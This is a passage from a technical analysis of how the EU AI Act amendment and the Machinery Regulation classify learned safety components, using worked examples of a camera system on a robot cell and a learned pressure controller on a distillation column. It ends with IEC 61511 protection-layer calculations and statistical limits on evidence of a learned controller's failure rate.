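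Two sets of rules are still a burden. ZVEI complains that their definitions of "safety component" conflict, and some notified bodies need a second designation. A body that assesses pressure equipment can also assess the AI requirements for now if it meets certain conditions, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Its designation will depend on codes for both the product and the technology. For a learned pressure controller, these would probably be AIP 0107, for pressure equipment, and AIH 0201, for machine learning on structured data. Systems that learn from their environment have a separate code, AIH 0205. The move spares machinery bodies this second designation, but it removes a check on whether they understand machine learning. The Machinery Regulation has its own competence rules for notified bodies, and the Commission cannot use its new power to add to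 them.

Critics worry about a gap in protection. Ståhl and Romani's article for the European Trade Union Confederation gives the example of a forklift with an AI-supported emergency brake. Because a forklift is a machine, the AI Act's requirements on data, logging and human oversight will not apply to the brake directly, but only in the form that the Commission gives them. Until the Commission does so, the content of those requirements remains unwritten, even if the brake stays in the high-risk category.

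The legislators required the Commission to ensure protection consistent with the AI Act by the date on which the Act's own duties begin for other products. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide to the amendment, therefore describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped.

This is a good answer as long as the Commission adopts the delegated acts on time. High-risk duties for products in Annex I would not have started before 2 August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A, so the move itself takes no protection from workers before that date. The same regulation did, however, delay those duties by a year, from August 2027, for all Annex I products. If the delegated acts are late, or if Parliament or the Council objects to them, Article 2(2) does not restore the AI Act's duties in the meantime. The gap would be partial, because machines would still have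 to meet the rest of the Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour.

### Critical infrastructure, and whether a refinery counts

Annex III, point 2 covers safety components that help to run critical digital infrastructure, control road traffic, or supply water, gas, heating or electricity. A system can be high-risk under this point even if it is not part of a product listed in Annex I and does not undergo a third-party assessment. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), these systems are high-risk because a failure could endanger people on a large scale and seriously disrupt ordinary life.

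According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft sets a further condition that the organisation using the system must be a "critical entity", which a member state has designated under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same model could then be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one. The organisation does not have to tell the AI vendor about its designation and may just demand high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents, so the vendor may never learn the reason.

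A refinery or chemical plant does not normally fall under point 2, because petrol, plastics and solvents are not on the list. A refinery may well be designated as a critical entity, since the resilience directive covers oil refining, but designation does not bring a plant under point 2.

Parts of a refinery or chemical plant may still be included. Many of these sites have their own power stations, and some sell electricity to the grid or heat to a nearby town. A learned safety component in that power station could fall under point 2 if the operator is a critical entity. One of the European Commission's examples supports this. It excludes patrol robots in heating plants because they can only detect problems and not intervene, and the Commission would hardly need that reason if heating plants were outside the category. Steam that a refinery makes only for its own columns is much harder to describe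 as a supply of heating. "Gas" is slightly ambiguous, since a chemical plant may sell nitrogen or chlorine, but its place beside water, heating and electricity suggests the fuel people burn at home.

The Commission's draft also interprets "safety component" more narrowly for infrastructure than for products. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network qualifies, but a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline does not, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently of it. This further supports counting independent protection when classifying a learned controller, although it comes from a different part of the draft. For products, however, the Commission lists maintenance prediction as a possible safety function, so the same tool might count as a safety component on a pressure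 vessel but not on a pipeline.

The July amendment makes this narrow reading doubtful. The May draft guidelines exclude systems that merely optimise infrastructure, but the amendment's rule on dangerous failures, in Article 6(1b), is not limited to products. Suppose a learned controller adjusts the fuel in a power station's boiler to save money, and a bad setting could cause an explosion. It would be an optimiser under the draft but a safety component under the amendment. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal the next day. A cautious operator would follow the regulation over the guidelines, because only the regulation is binding.

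Providers of some Annex III systems can avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) by showing that the system has only a narrow, supportive role. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to be of little use for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects the equipment has a much larger role.

### Dates

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force and machinery moves to Section B |
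| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the old Machinery Directive |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the delegated acts on overlapping duties in Section A |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III systems, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for Section A products, and the machinery delegated acts must apply |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, still shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a separate measure on digitalisation and common specifications, would amend the Machinery Regulation again, so machinery manufacturers should track it too.

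Under Article 111(2), a vendor that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This could be worth a lot to the maker of a standard gas detector. It is less clear how the rule applies to a learned controller that the vendor retrains on data from each customer's plant. The software around the model may be identical, but the parameters that determine the controller's behaviour are new, and an authority could reasonably treat each version as a different design.

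### Examples A and B

In **Example A**, if the plant's engineers added the learned controller to an existing column, the answer to question 1 is probably no, because the controller was never part of a pressure product that anyone sold. If a supplier sells the controller and column as one assembly, an independent trip may determine whether the controller is a safety component. Without one, the controller is clearly a safety component, and the supplier moves on to question 2.

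The European Union's *Directive 2014/68/EU* (2014) covers equipment designed for pressures more than 0.5 bar above atmospheric and sorts it into categories by hazard. Manufacturers can assess only the lowest category entirely by themselves. A large column full of hot, flammable liquid normally belongs to a higher one, so the answer to question 2 is yes. Pressure equipment is in Section A, so the supplier must meet the AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2028. Question 4 does not change this if the column makes solvents.

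In **Example B**, the camera system is a safety component under the AI Act, and the product law is the Machinery Regulation. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the machines and components that need stricter assessment, including those whose safety functions rely on self-evolving behaviour. The answer to question 2 is therefore yes if the trained model's behaviour counts as self-evolving. Machinery is in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, and an ordinary factory is not critical infrastructure, so the manufacturer follows the Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027 and the new AI requirements in that regulation's Annex III once the delegated acts apply.

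Article 111(2) may not protect the manufacturer of the camera system, because it limits when the AI Act applies to older systems, while the new duties for machinery will be in the Machinery Regulation. Unless the delegated acts include a similar exception, every unit sold after the new requirements start to apply may have to meet them, even if the firm first sold that camera model in 2027. The firm would then need evidence about training images it collected years earlier, so it makes sense to start keeping those records now.

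## Meeting the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour

The maker of the camera system in Example B must involve a notified body if the system's trained model has "self-evolving behaviour". The Machinery Regulation uses this phrase repeatedly but never defines it. The phrase clearly covers models that continue to learn in use, but it is much less clear whether it covers frozen models, which most manufacturers install.

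### The two entries in Annex I

Part A of Annex I contains the six product categories for which the European Union prescribes the strictest assessment. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle servicing lifts. The other two involve machine learning:

- Item 5 covers safety components that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".
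- Item 6 covers machines with a built-in system of this kind, if nobody has placed the system on the market independently.

In Example B, item 5 applies to a firm that sells the camera system to robot manufacturers. Item 6 applies to a robot manufacturer that trains the same model for its own robot cells, even though a built-in system does not meet the Regulation's definition of a safety component. The strict assessment under item 6 covers only the learned system, so the manufacturer can still assess the arm and its brakes itself.

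A robot manufacturer can also buy a camera system that a notified body has already assessed. According to recital 54 of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), the manufacturer then doesn't need another third-party assessment just because it builds that system into a robot cell. It remains responsible for installation mistakes, such as mounting the cameras too high to see a kneeling worker, which the component's certificate doesn't cover. A factory that builds a robot cell for its own use counts as a manufacturer and has the same duties.

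Recital 54 also explains why the legislators listed these systems: their dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity might considerably increase the probability and severity of harm. Article 6(7) sets the general test for Part A. A category must present a serious inherent potential risk and meet at least one of these conditions:

- No harmonised standards or common specifications cover the relevant requirements.
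- Similar serious accidents keep happening because of risks that remain after the manufacturer's protective measures.
- Manufacturers keep misapplying the standards, and inspections have not led to major improvements.
- Existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain for a new category or technology.

Learned safety systems best fit the condition on uncertain methods, and they probably fit the one on missing standards too. Their accident history is too short for them to fit the other two. The European Commission was already concerned about the uncertainty when it proposed the law in *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery products* (2021). In the explanatory memorandum, it questioned whether manufacturers could carry out a full risk assessment of a machine learning application before selling it.

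The listing need not be permanent, because the Commission can move a category from Part A to Part B by delegated act. Article 6(7) would support such a move once good standards and reliable assessment methods exist. After such a move, manufacturers who followed the standards could assess their own products.

### The three assessment routes

The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, stated in draft minutes from April that products in Part A must involve a notified body. Article 25(2) gives the manufacturer a choice of three routes:

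| Route | What the notified body does | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Module B, then module C | Examines the design and certifies a type. The manufacturer then makes sure that every unit matches it | A camera system made in series with a frozen model |
| Module H | Approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system, including its design work | A firm that often releases new models |
| Module G | Examines one individual product | A robot cell built for a single customer |

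Modules B and C work well for a frozen model, because the type can include the exact parameters, the detection threshold and the software that prepares the images. A model that keeps learning may differ from the certified type after its first night in service. Its manufacturer would have to define the type as a learning process with fixed limits and convince the notified body that every model the process could produce is safe. Module H doesn't remove this difficulty, because a quality system controls what the manufacturer's staff do, but the learning takes place in a customer's factory.

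### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

"Self-evolving behaviour" can be read narrowly, as behaviour that changes as a system continues to learn, or broadly, as any behaviour acquired through machine learning, even if the model is frozen.

The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading. A frozen model does not evolve by itself and changes only when engineers replace it. Annex III also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, which suggests that the rules concern changes after the sale. The best evidence is recital 55, under which the rules on third-party assessment should not apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving". The installed camera system cannot learn if it contains no training code.

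But the same sentence in recital 55 describes the excluded software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". That description fits a neural network poorly, since nobody programmed the network to recognise a kneeling person. A frozen model therefore falls between the software that recital 55 includes and the software it excludes.

The reasons in recital 54 favour the broad reading, because a frozen model also depends on its training data and is just as opaque as one that keeps learning. The narrow reading would also leave items 5 and 6 with very little to cover. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III forbids changes during learning that could lead to a hazardous situation, so few manufacturers are likely to sell a safety function that keeps learning. This argument is strong but not conclusive. The legislators may have wanted a rule in place before such products arrived, and recital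 12 does refer to machinery that can "learn to perform new actions" and become more autonomous.

The drafting history can support either side. The 2021 proposal, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* (2023) reproduces, took its definition of an "artificial intelligence system" from the proposed AI Act. The Commission's memorandum gave "machinery embedding AI systems, which fulfil a safety function" as an example of a new high-risk category. That would have included frozen models, because the proposed AI Act at the time defined AI by a list of techniques that included machine learning.

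The final Regulation does not define AI and uses "self-evolving behaviour" instead. Supporters of the narrow reading can argue that the legislators changed the wording to cover a smaller category. Supporters of the broad reading can reply that the old list of techniques also included expert systems and statistical methods, and that the legislators only wanted to drop those. This reply is incomplete because the words "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough to drop expert systems, so "self-evolving" ought to add something.

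The testing and certification firm Intertek supports the broad reading in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, which summarises an article by Pierrick Balaire, one of the firm's directors. The full text is in Cristal Standards (2025). Balaire argues that the Regulation applies based on a system's capability, regardless of when it learned, and he would include even reinforcement learning systems "frozen" after training. He presents the narrow reading as what many technologists would assume. He does not discuss recital 55, the main obstacle to his view, and Intertek sells assurance services for AI, so the broad reading would bring it business. He may still be right, particularly about opacity.

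IBF Solutions, a consultancy on CE marking, presents the passage on "intended evolution" in Annex III as the Regulation's definition of AI. The passage is hard to accept as a definition because it only specifies which hazards manufacturers must assess. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, repeats "intended evolution" without explaining it.

A European Commission guide could help, but no final guide has settled the point. The Commission began recruiting experts to revise its old machinery guide with its *Call for expression of interest* (2025). IBF Solutions reports that the new guide is due in the fourth quarter of 2026 and that the draft chapters dated 18 October 2026, which cover selected Annex III requirements, may still change. Even the final guide will not bind the Court of Justice.

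The narrow reading fits the wording slightly better, but the broad reading better fits the purpose of the listing, which the Court of Justice gives a lot of weight when it interprets EU law. A manufacturer therefore shouldn't rely on the narrow reading without legal advice. If an authority later disagrees with that reading, the manufacturer will have sold a safety system without a mandatory assessment.

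A manufacturer should also check that its "frozen" system stays the same in service. Suppose the cameras update a stored picture of the empty floor every hour, so that a newly placed pallet does not keep stopping the arm. The network's parameters never change, but the system's response to the same image depends on recent images. "Partially self-evolving" could cover this behaviour even on the narrow reading.

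### What the narrow reading would change

The narrow reading helps a manufacturer who builds the system into a machine much more than one who sells it separately. The table shows the results for a frozen model in Example B.

| | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Camera system sold separately | Part B, item 15. Self-assessment only with suitable harmonised standards. Probably high-risk under the AI Act | Part A, item 5. Notified body required. High-risk |
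| Same model built into a robot cell | Not listed. Self-assessment allowed. Not high-risk | Part A, item 6. Notified body required for the learned system. High-risk |

Item 15 in Part B covers "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", whatever technology they use. The maker of a separately sold camera system could assess it without a notified body only by following harmonised standards that are specific to that category and cover all the relevant requirements. The system would probably also be high-risk, because the Commission's draft guidelines treat this conditional option to self-assess as a requirement for third-party assessment.

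Part B has no equivalent of Part A's item 6 for the built-in model. An ordinary industrial robot is not in Annex I, so on the narrow reading its manufacturer could assess the whole cell, including the trained model, under module A. The product would then need no third-party assessment, and the model would not be high-risk under the AI Act. The AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation by 2028 would not apply to the model either, because they cover only high-risk systems.

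The narrow reading of "self-evolving" could also remove the AI-supported forklift brake in Ståhl and Romani's article from the high-risk category, without any further change in the law, if the forklift's manufacturer trains and freezes the braking model itself.

### Evolution in the risk assessment

A manufacturer must meet the essential requirements in Annex III whether or not it needs a notified body, but some of them apply only to self-evolving systems:

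| Requirement | Applies to |
|---|---|
| Include foreseeable evolution in the risk assessment | Self-evolving machinery |
| Prevent hazardous changes to settings or rules | All machinery control systems |
| Stay within the defined task and movement space | Self-evolving control systems |
| Keep a one-year record of safety decisions | Self-evolving control systems |
| Keep a five-year log of software versions | All machinery control systems |
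| Allow correction at all times | Self-evolving control systems |
| Identify and protect critical software | All machinery |

Annex III is worded differently from Annex I. It refers to "self-evolving behaviour or logic" in machinery "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", without mentioning machine learning or, in most places, safety functions. The special rules of section 1.2.1 can therefore apply to a compressor's speed controller that keeps learning, even though it performs no safety function and is not listed in Part A of Annex I.

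Part B of Annex III requires the risk assessment to cover hazards from the machine's intended evolution that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale. Recital 32 adds software updates that the manufacturer already plans at that time. If the model in Example B is frozen, the manufacturer would show the assessor that nothing in the installed system can alter it and list any planned updates with their risks.

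The cameras that update their picture of the empty floor need a fuller analysis. A worker who stands still for an hour while repairing a conveyor might become part of the stored background and stop triggering the system. An assessor would expect the manufacturer to identify this hazard, prevent it (for example, by blocking updates near any detected person) and test the safeguard with a motionless figure.

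The European Union specifies no minimum number of scenarios, no period over which the manufacturer must predict the model's behaviour and no acceptable rate of failing to detect people. The word "intended" also excludes much of what engineers call drift. For example, the machine has not evolved if the factory introduces dark uniforms that the model detects poorly. The manufacturer must still consider such changes under its general duty to identify hazards in foreseeable use.

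### Changes to settings or rules during learning

Section 1.2.1, on control systems, requires the manufacturer to set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. It forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". A later paragraph requires designers to prevent such changes, so a warning in the manual is not enough.

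For Example B, the manufacturer could specify the area the cameras must cover, the smallest visible part of a person that must cause a stop, and the longest permitted delay. It would then show that the parameters are in write-protected memory, that the system checks them at every start, and that factory staff cannot raise the detection threshold to prevent false stops.

This rule is very hard to apply to continuing learning, because almost any change to a neural network's parameters "could" make it fail to detect a person in some image. Read literally, the rule would forbid continuing learning in a safety function unless something outside the model prevents the dangerous result. A more practical assessor might accept changes that pass a fixed test before they take effect, but the Regulation sets no such test. It also does not define "learning phase", which might mean a week of adjustment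 at the customer's site or the machine's whole working life.

Section 1.2.1 also states that errors in the control logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations". No trained detector can guarantee this if a missed person counts as an error in the logic. Annex III allows for cases where the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet fully, but the design must then come as close to it as possible. The manufacturer of Example B can't rely on this too heavily, because a laser scanner that stops the arm for any object may protect people better, and an assessor could reasonably ask why the manufacturer did not use one.

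### The defined task and movement space

A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space". In Example B, the ordinary motion controller moves the arm, and the camera system can only stop it. The manufacturer would show a drawing of the arm's maximum reach, along with the mechanical stops or conventional safety controller that limits the arm to that reach.

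It would also have to show that the cameras cover enough floor around that space. Suppose people approach at 1.6 metres per second, and the cameras, logic and brakes together take 0.6 seconds to stop the arm. A person covers almost a metre in that time, so the detection area must extend at least that far beyond the arm's reach, plus a margin for measurement errors.

The movement space is easy to measure once the manufacturer has defined it, but the Regulation gives no rule for choosing its size. The term "task" is vaguer. If the model fails to detect a worker and the arm keeps welding, the machine is still doing its defined task inside its defined space, so the clause does not cover this failure, which is the most dangerous one in Example B.

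### Records and version logs

Self-evolving control systems must allow data to be recorded on the "safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year. The Regulation does not specify how detailed the record must be. Suppose Example B has four cameras that each take ten images a second, day and night. Storing a year of images, about 1.26 billion at 100 kilobytes each, would take about 126 terabytes. Storing only a 50-byte entry for each image, with the time, the model's score and the decision, would take about 63 gigabytes.

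The short entries would show that the model detected nobody at 14:03, but not whether somebody was there. A better design might keep all the short entries, the images from just before and after every stop, and a rolling store of recent images that is preserved when someone presses the emergency stop button. The manufacturer could demonstrate that this works by staging a missed detection and reconstructing it from the record. The manufacturer would also need to follow data protection law, because the images show workers.

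Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift accident in which the driver and a safety representative have no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The one-year record would only partly solve this, because it exists "exclusively" so that the manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and the clause gives workers no access to it. On the narrow reading, a frozen model would not need the record.

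The version log applies to all machinery control systems. For five years after each upload, it must trace data about interventions and the versions of safety software installed since the machine went on the market or into service. In Example B, a useful entry would identify the parameters, the detection threshold and the image-processing software, and record who installed them and when. Changing the threshold alone can make a safe detector dangerous, so the manufacturer should treat that change as a new version.

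The requirement to log "uploaded" software is unclear for models that keep learning in use. If a model updates itself every night, nobody uploads anything, so a manufacturer might argue that the log can stay empty. An assessor should probably reject this argument, because an empty log would not show what software was running. Logging every update would produce about 1,800 versions per machine over five years, which would be easy to store but hard to investigate.

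The two retention periods also differ, so two years after an accident, an investigator could still find out which version was running, but the record of its decisions may be gone. The Regulation doesn't clearly require the manufacturer to keep the old parameters. Manufacturers must separately keep technical documentation for ten years, including "source code or programming logic" where relevant, but the Regulation defines source code as something humans can understand, and a list of network parameters doesn't fit that definition. A careful manufacturer would keep a working copy of every version so that it can rerun the model on the images from an accident.

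### Correction at all times

The Machinery Regulation requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct a self-evolving machine to maintain its "inherent safety". Correcting a trained model takes longer than correcting a wrong pressure limit. If the model in Example B misses kneeling workers, the manufacturer has to collect images, retrain the model and test the new version, which may take weeks.

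The manufacturer would therefore do better to show how the factory can make the robot cell safe in the meantime. A supervisor might stop the arm, restore an earlier version of the model, or switch from the cameras to a laser scanner. An assessor could test each option with the network cable unplugged, since a correction that depends on a remote server is not available at all times.

The European Union does not specify who must be able to make the correction or how quickly. The term "inherent safety" is also confusing, because elsewhere in Annex III inherently safe design means removing a hazard from the machine itself, for example by making the arm too weak to injure anyone. A camera system that stops a dangerous arm is a protective measure, which comes lower in the required order of priority.

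### Identifying and protecting the software

Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires manufacturers to identify software and data critical for compliance and protect them "adequately" against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely, make that information easily accessible at all times, and collect evidence of any intervention in the software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not.

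In Example B, the manufacturer could display the current model version, reject updates without a valid digital signature, and log failed attempts to install them. An assessor could then change one parameter in a copy of the model and check that the system does not start. Connecting another device must also not create a hazardous situation, so the assessor might plug a maintenance laptop into the camera system while the arm is moving.

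The section is less clear about whether "data" includes the training images, which normally stay with the manufacturer. Tampering with them before training could produce a model that fails to detect people wearing a particular jacket, and the installed machine would still pass every check. The section covers critical data but doesn't say where it must be stored, so a careful manufacturer would also protect the training set.

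An attacker can also interfere with detection without altering any software, for instance by using a printed pattern that makes the model fail to detect a person. This falls under section 1.2.1, which requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. A certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme can give a presumption of conformity with both sections, but only for the requirements it covers, and it would not show that the model detects kneeling workers.

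### Standards and notified bodies

A harmonised standard cannot exempt a manufacturer whose product falls under Part A from assessment by a notified body, but it could supply the measurable criteria that Annex III lacks. According to the Machinery Expert Group, the Commission had not yet published any decision citing standards under the Regulation in April 2026. CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a construction equipment industry summary of the group's meeting, reports that the Commission intends to carry over the vast majority of existing standards from the old Machinery Directive.

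Those standards will help the manufacturer of Example B with brakes, wiring and emergency stops. They are unlikely to settle how to test a trained detector, because experts wrote most of them for conventional equipment. Compliance with AI Act standards can temporarily give high-risk AI systems a presumption of conformity, but on the narrow reading a frozen model built into a robot cell would not be high-risk, so it could not benefit from that presumption.

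The Regulation's rules on notified bodies have applied since 20 January 2024, three years before most of its other rules, so that member states could designate bodies in advance. Example B requires a body designated for item 5 or item 6. The manufacturer should check for this in the EU's public register of notified bodies, and then ask which of the body's staff have assessed trained models before.

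On the broad reading, every new frozen model that performs a safety function in a machine would need an assessment from 20 January 2027, which would give notified bodies much more work. Many applicants would be small or medium-sized, as about 98% of machinery companies are, according to recital 27. Under the Regulation, notified bodies should consider this when they set their fees. But except for crisis-relevant goods during an official EU emergency, a manufacturer whose product falls under Part A cannot assess it itself, even if no notified body is available. A manufacturer that cannot find one in time would have to delay the product or use a conventional device, such as a laser scanner, for the safety function.

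## Setting the required risk reduction in a process plant

The Machinery Regulation mostly determines who has to assess a learned component. Engineers at a process plant must also decide how much protection to put around it. Under IEC 61511, they estimate how often ordinary control will fail dangerously, decide how often an accident would be tolerable, and calculate how much protection is needed to make up the difference. When the controller is learned, the failure estimate is the weak point in this method.

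### Protection layers

The engineers begin with a hazard and risk assessment, which describes each hazardous event, its causes, its likelihood and its consequences. They then share out the necessary risk reduction among *protection layers*. IEC draws these as shells around the process:

- Control and monitoring includes the basic process control system (BPCS) and the operators who watch it.
- Prevention includes relief valves, alarms that an operator has to act on, and the safety instrumented system (SIS).
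- Mitigation limits the harm after a release, for example with water sprays.
- Emergency response comes from the plant's own staff and then from the surrounding community.

In its guidance on the standard, IEC observes that plants often assign a safety function to an SIS only where safer process design or a mechanical device would be difficult. The SIS must then provide the risk reduction that the other layers do not. If engineers overestimate how much the controller or the relief valve reduces risk, they will specify too weak a trip.

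A common way to do the sum is *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA). The analyst takes one chain of events at a time, starting with an initiating event, such as a control failure, and assumes that the accident happens only if every layer then fails:

accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

Each PFD is one layer's probability of failure on demand. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of each other and of the initiating event.

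### Reasons for separation

Engineers keep the SIS apart from ordinary control mainly to avoid common cause failures. IEC identifies sensors, logic, wiring and final elements (usually valves) as the places to separate them. In Example A, the trip should therefore have its own shut-off valve and transmitters. According to the guidance, a plant that shares one valve or one sensor between the two systems will have difficulty meeting even SIL 1.

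Separation also lets engineers change the basic process control system without reassessing the safety case for the trip. However, IEC warns that uncontrolled changes to the control system can increase the number of demands on the safety instrumented system.

### Two limits on ordinary control

IEC 61511 limits what engineers may assume about a BPCS that they have not built to the safety standard.

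When a failure of the basic process control system (BPCS) starts the hazardous event, the standard limits how reliable the BPCS can be assumed to be. The 2016 wording does not allow an assumed dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, according to Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis, who has worked on the US committee for the standard since 1994 and reads out the wording in a podcast. That is 0.088 failures a year, or about one every eleven years, and most companies round it to 0.1 a year. IEC explains that a lower rate would fall within the SIL bands. Assuming one would mean claiming SIL 1 performance for equipment that was not designed or tested to SIL 1.

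Marszal considers the limit pessimistic for conventional loops, since it implies ten dangerous failures a year in a small plant with 100 loops. He accepts it partly because staff can usually alter an ordinary control loop, or switch it to manual, without a formal change procedure.

An analyst can infer little about learned controllers from experience with conventional loops. The standard stops engineers from assuming a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, but this limit isn't evidence that any particular controller is that reliable. An analyst who enters 0.1 failures a year for a learned controller because that is the number in the company's LOPA manual is assuming almost the lowest rate the standard allows.

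The other limit applies when engineers use the BPCS as protection, for example to cut the steam back when the pressure is high but still below the trip limit. The 2003 edition required the claimed risk reduction to be below a factor of 10. According to Kenexis, the 2016 edition also allows a factor of exactly 10, which corresponds to a PFD of 0.1. Even for a claim this small, IEC expects a reliability analysis or performance data, along with control over who can change the function.

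The 2016 edition also lets the analyst count only one BPCS layer if the BPCS caused the event, and at most two otherwise. Marszal's own fault tree analyses suggest a reason for these limits. Two functions that share only the central processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100, but the shared processor keeps a larger set from reaching 1,000.

A hot backup controller does not count as another layer, because the edition does not treat it as independent of the primary controller. This should apply even more strongly to a second copy of a learned controller, which will make the same mistake as the first when it receives the same inputs.

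### Example A by layer of protection analysis

Suppose the company that runs the column tolerates a rupture from loss of steam control at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ times a year, or about once in 330,000 years. A relief valve has a PFD of 0.01. An alarm with its own pressure transmitter alerts the operator to shut off the steam by hand, and the alarm and operator together have a PFD of 0.1. The analyst assumes that every excursion would rupture the column if nothing stopped it.

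| | Conventional control | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous control failures per year | 0.1 | 1 |
| PFD of relief valve | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| PFD of alarm and operator | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ruptures per year without a trip | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| Tolerable ruptures per year | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Highest acceptable PFD for the trip | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| Resulting level | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |

The learned controller places one demand a year on the protection layers instead of one every ten years. With everything else unchanged, the trip's probability of failure on demand must be ten times lower to keep the risk the same.

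The shut-off valve in the earlier calculation had a PFD of 0.0044 with a yearly test. With conventional control, that is easily good enough. With the learned controller, the valve alone exceeds the whole allowance of 0.003, even though 0.0044 is within the SIL 2 band. Testing it twice a year would reduce its PFD to 0.0022 and leave 0.0008 for the transmitters and the logic, though the plant might prefer to fit a second valve. The specification should state the required PFD as well as the SIL, because a trip with a PFD of 0.009 would also be in the SIL 2 band but would allow three times the acceptable number of ruptures.

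Because the learned controller that caused the event is part of the basic process control system (BPCS), the analyst may count only one BPCS layer of protection. If the alarm appears on the BPCS screens, it is that layer. An automatic steam cutback in the same system would still be worth having, but the analyst could not take further credit for it in the calculation.

### More than one demand a year

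The trip's required performance rises quickly as the learned controller causes more excursions. At three excursions a year, the trip needs a PFD of 0.001, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The alarm and the trip then together reduce the risk by a factor of 10,000. Above that figure, according to Kenexis, the 2016 edition requires the engineers to reconsider the application. They might redesign the process or fit a larger relief valve, but restricting what the controller can do may be cheapest.

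The method for setting the required risk reduction changes when the trip has to act more than once a year. If the operator stops nine out of ten pressure excursions, the controller would have to cause more than ten a year to reach that point. If the pressure rises too fast for the operator to respond, more than one a year is enough.

IEC advises engineers to treat a trip with frequent demands as a continuous function, because the trip's own failure rate then largely determines how often accidents happen. A trip that fails silently stays broken until the next test or the next demand, whichever comes first. If demands are rare, the test usually comes first, so testing more often prevents accidents. If demands come every month and tests every year, a demand will nearly always reveal the fault before a test does.

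The low-demand formula also gives absurd results when demands are frequent. With a trip failure rate of λ a year, a yearly test and twelve demands a year, it predicts 12 × λ/2 = 6λ unanswered demands a year. That is six for every failure of the trip, but the first unanswered demand would reveal the fault.

Suppose the trip in Example A has to act three times a year. The relief valve is its only backup, so the trip may fail dangerously at most 3 × 10⁻⁶ / 0.01 = 3 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, or 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which is SIL 3. The alarm no longer counts in the calculation, because it only reduces how often the trip must act, and in this mode IEC does not let engineers use the demand rate or the test interval to choose the SIL. A company that installed a learned controller to save steam could therefore need a SIL 3 trip.

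### Evidence for a learned controller's failure rate

The table's figure of one failure a year is an assumption. The best-known plant that could supply real evidence closely resembles Example A. Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted its reinforcement learning controller after the controller had run a distillation column for almost a year. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding actions that lead to good results.) Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators had previously adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady and recover waste heat. The developers trained the model on a simulator built from plant data, not on the column itself. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the controller is still in routine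 use.

This is good evidence that a learned controller can run a real column well, but much weaker evidence about rare dangerous failures, even if the controller had none.

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in a time T is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. A failure-free period of length T therefore rules out only rates above 3/T with 95% confidence. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Yokogawa's AI Is adopted at ENEOS Materials chemical plant* mentions a 35-day period in the trial, which gives the first row below.

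| Time without a dangerous failure | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 35 days | 31 a year |
| 1 year | 3 a year |
| 5 years | 0.6 a year |
| 30 years | 0.1 a year |

A year without a failure would not be enough to show that the controller fails at most once a year, the rate used in Example A. An analyst who took the cautious value of three failures a year would need a trip at the edge of SIL 3. Showing that the controller is as reliable as a conventional loop is supposed to be would take 30 years without a failure.

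Thirty columns running for one year each would provide the same amount of experience, but only if they used the same model under similar conditions. If the vendor trains a new model on each column's data, there are thirty different controllers, each with one year of experience. Retraining raises the same problem within a single plant, since the old record was collected with the old parameters.

The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful. A trained model's failures are mostly systematic, so they cluster in the conditions it handles badly. A controller might run for three years without trouble and then fail four times in the week when the plant first processes a heavier feed. A simulator can generate far more operating experience than any plant, but one built from the plant's own records may not include the heavier feed either.

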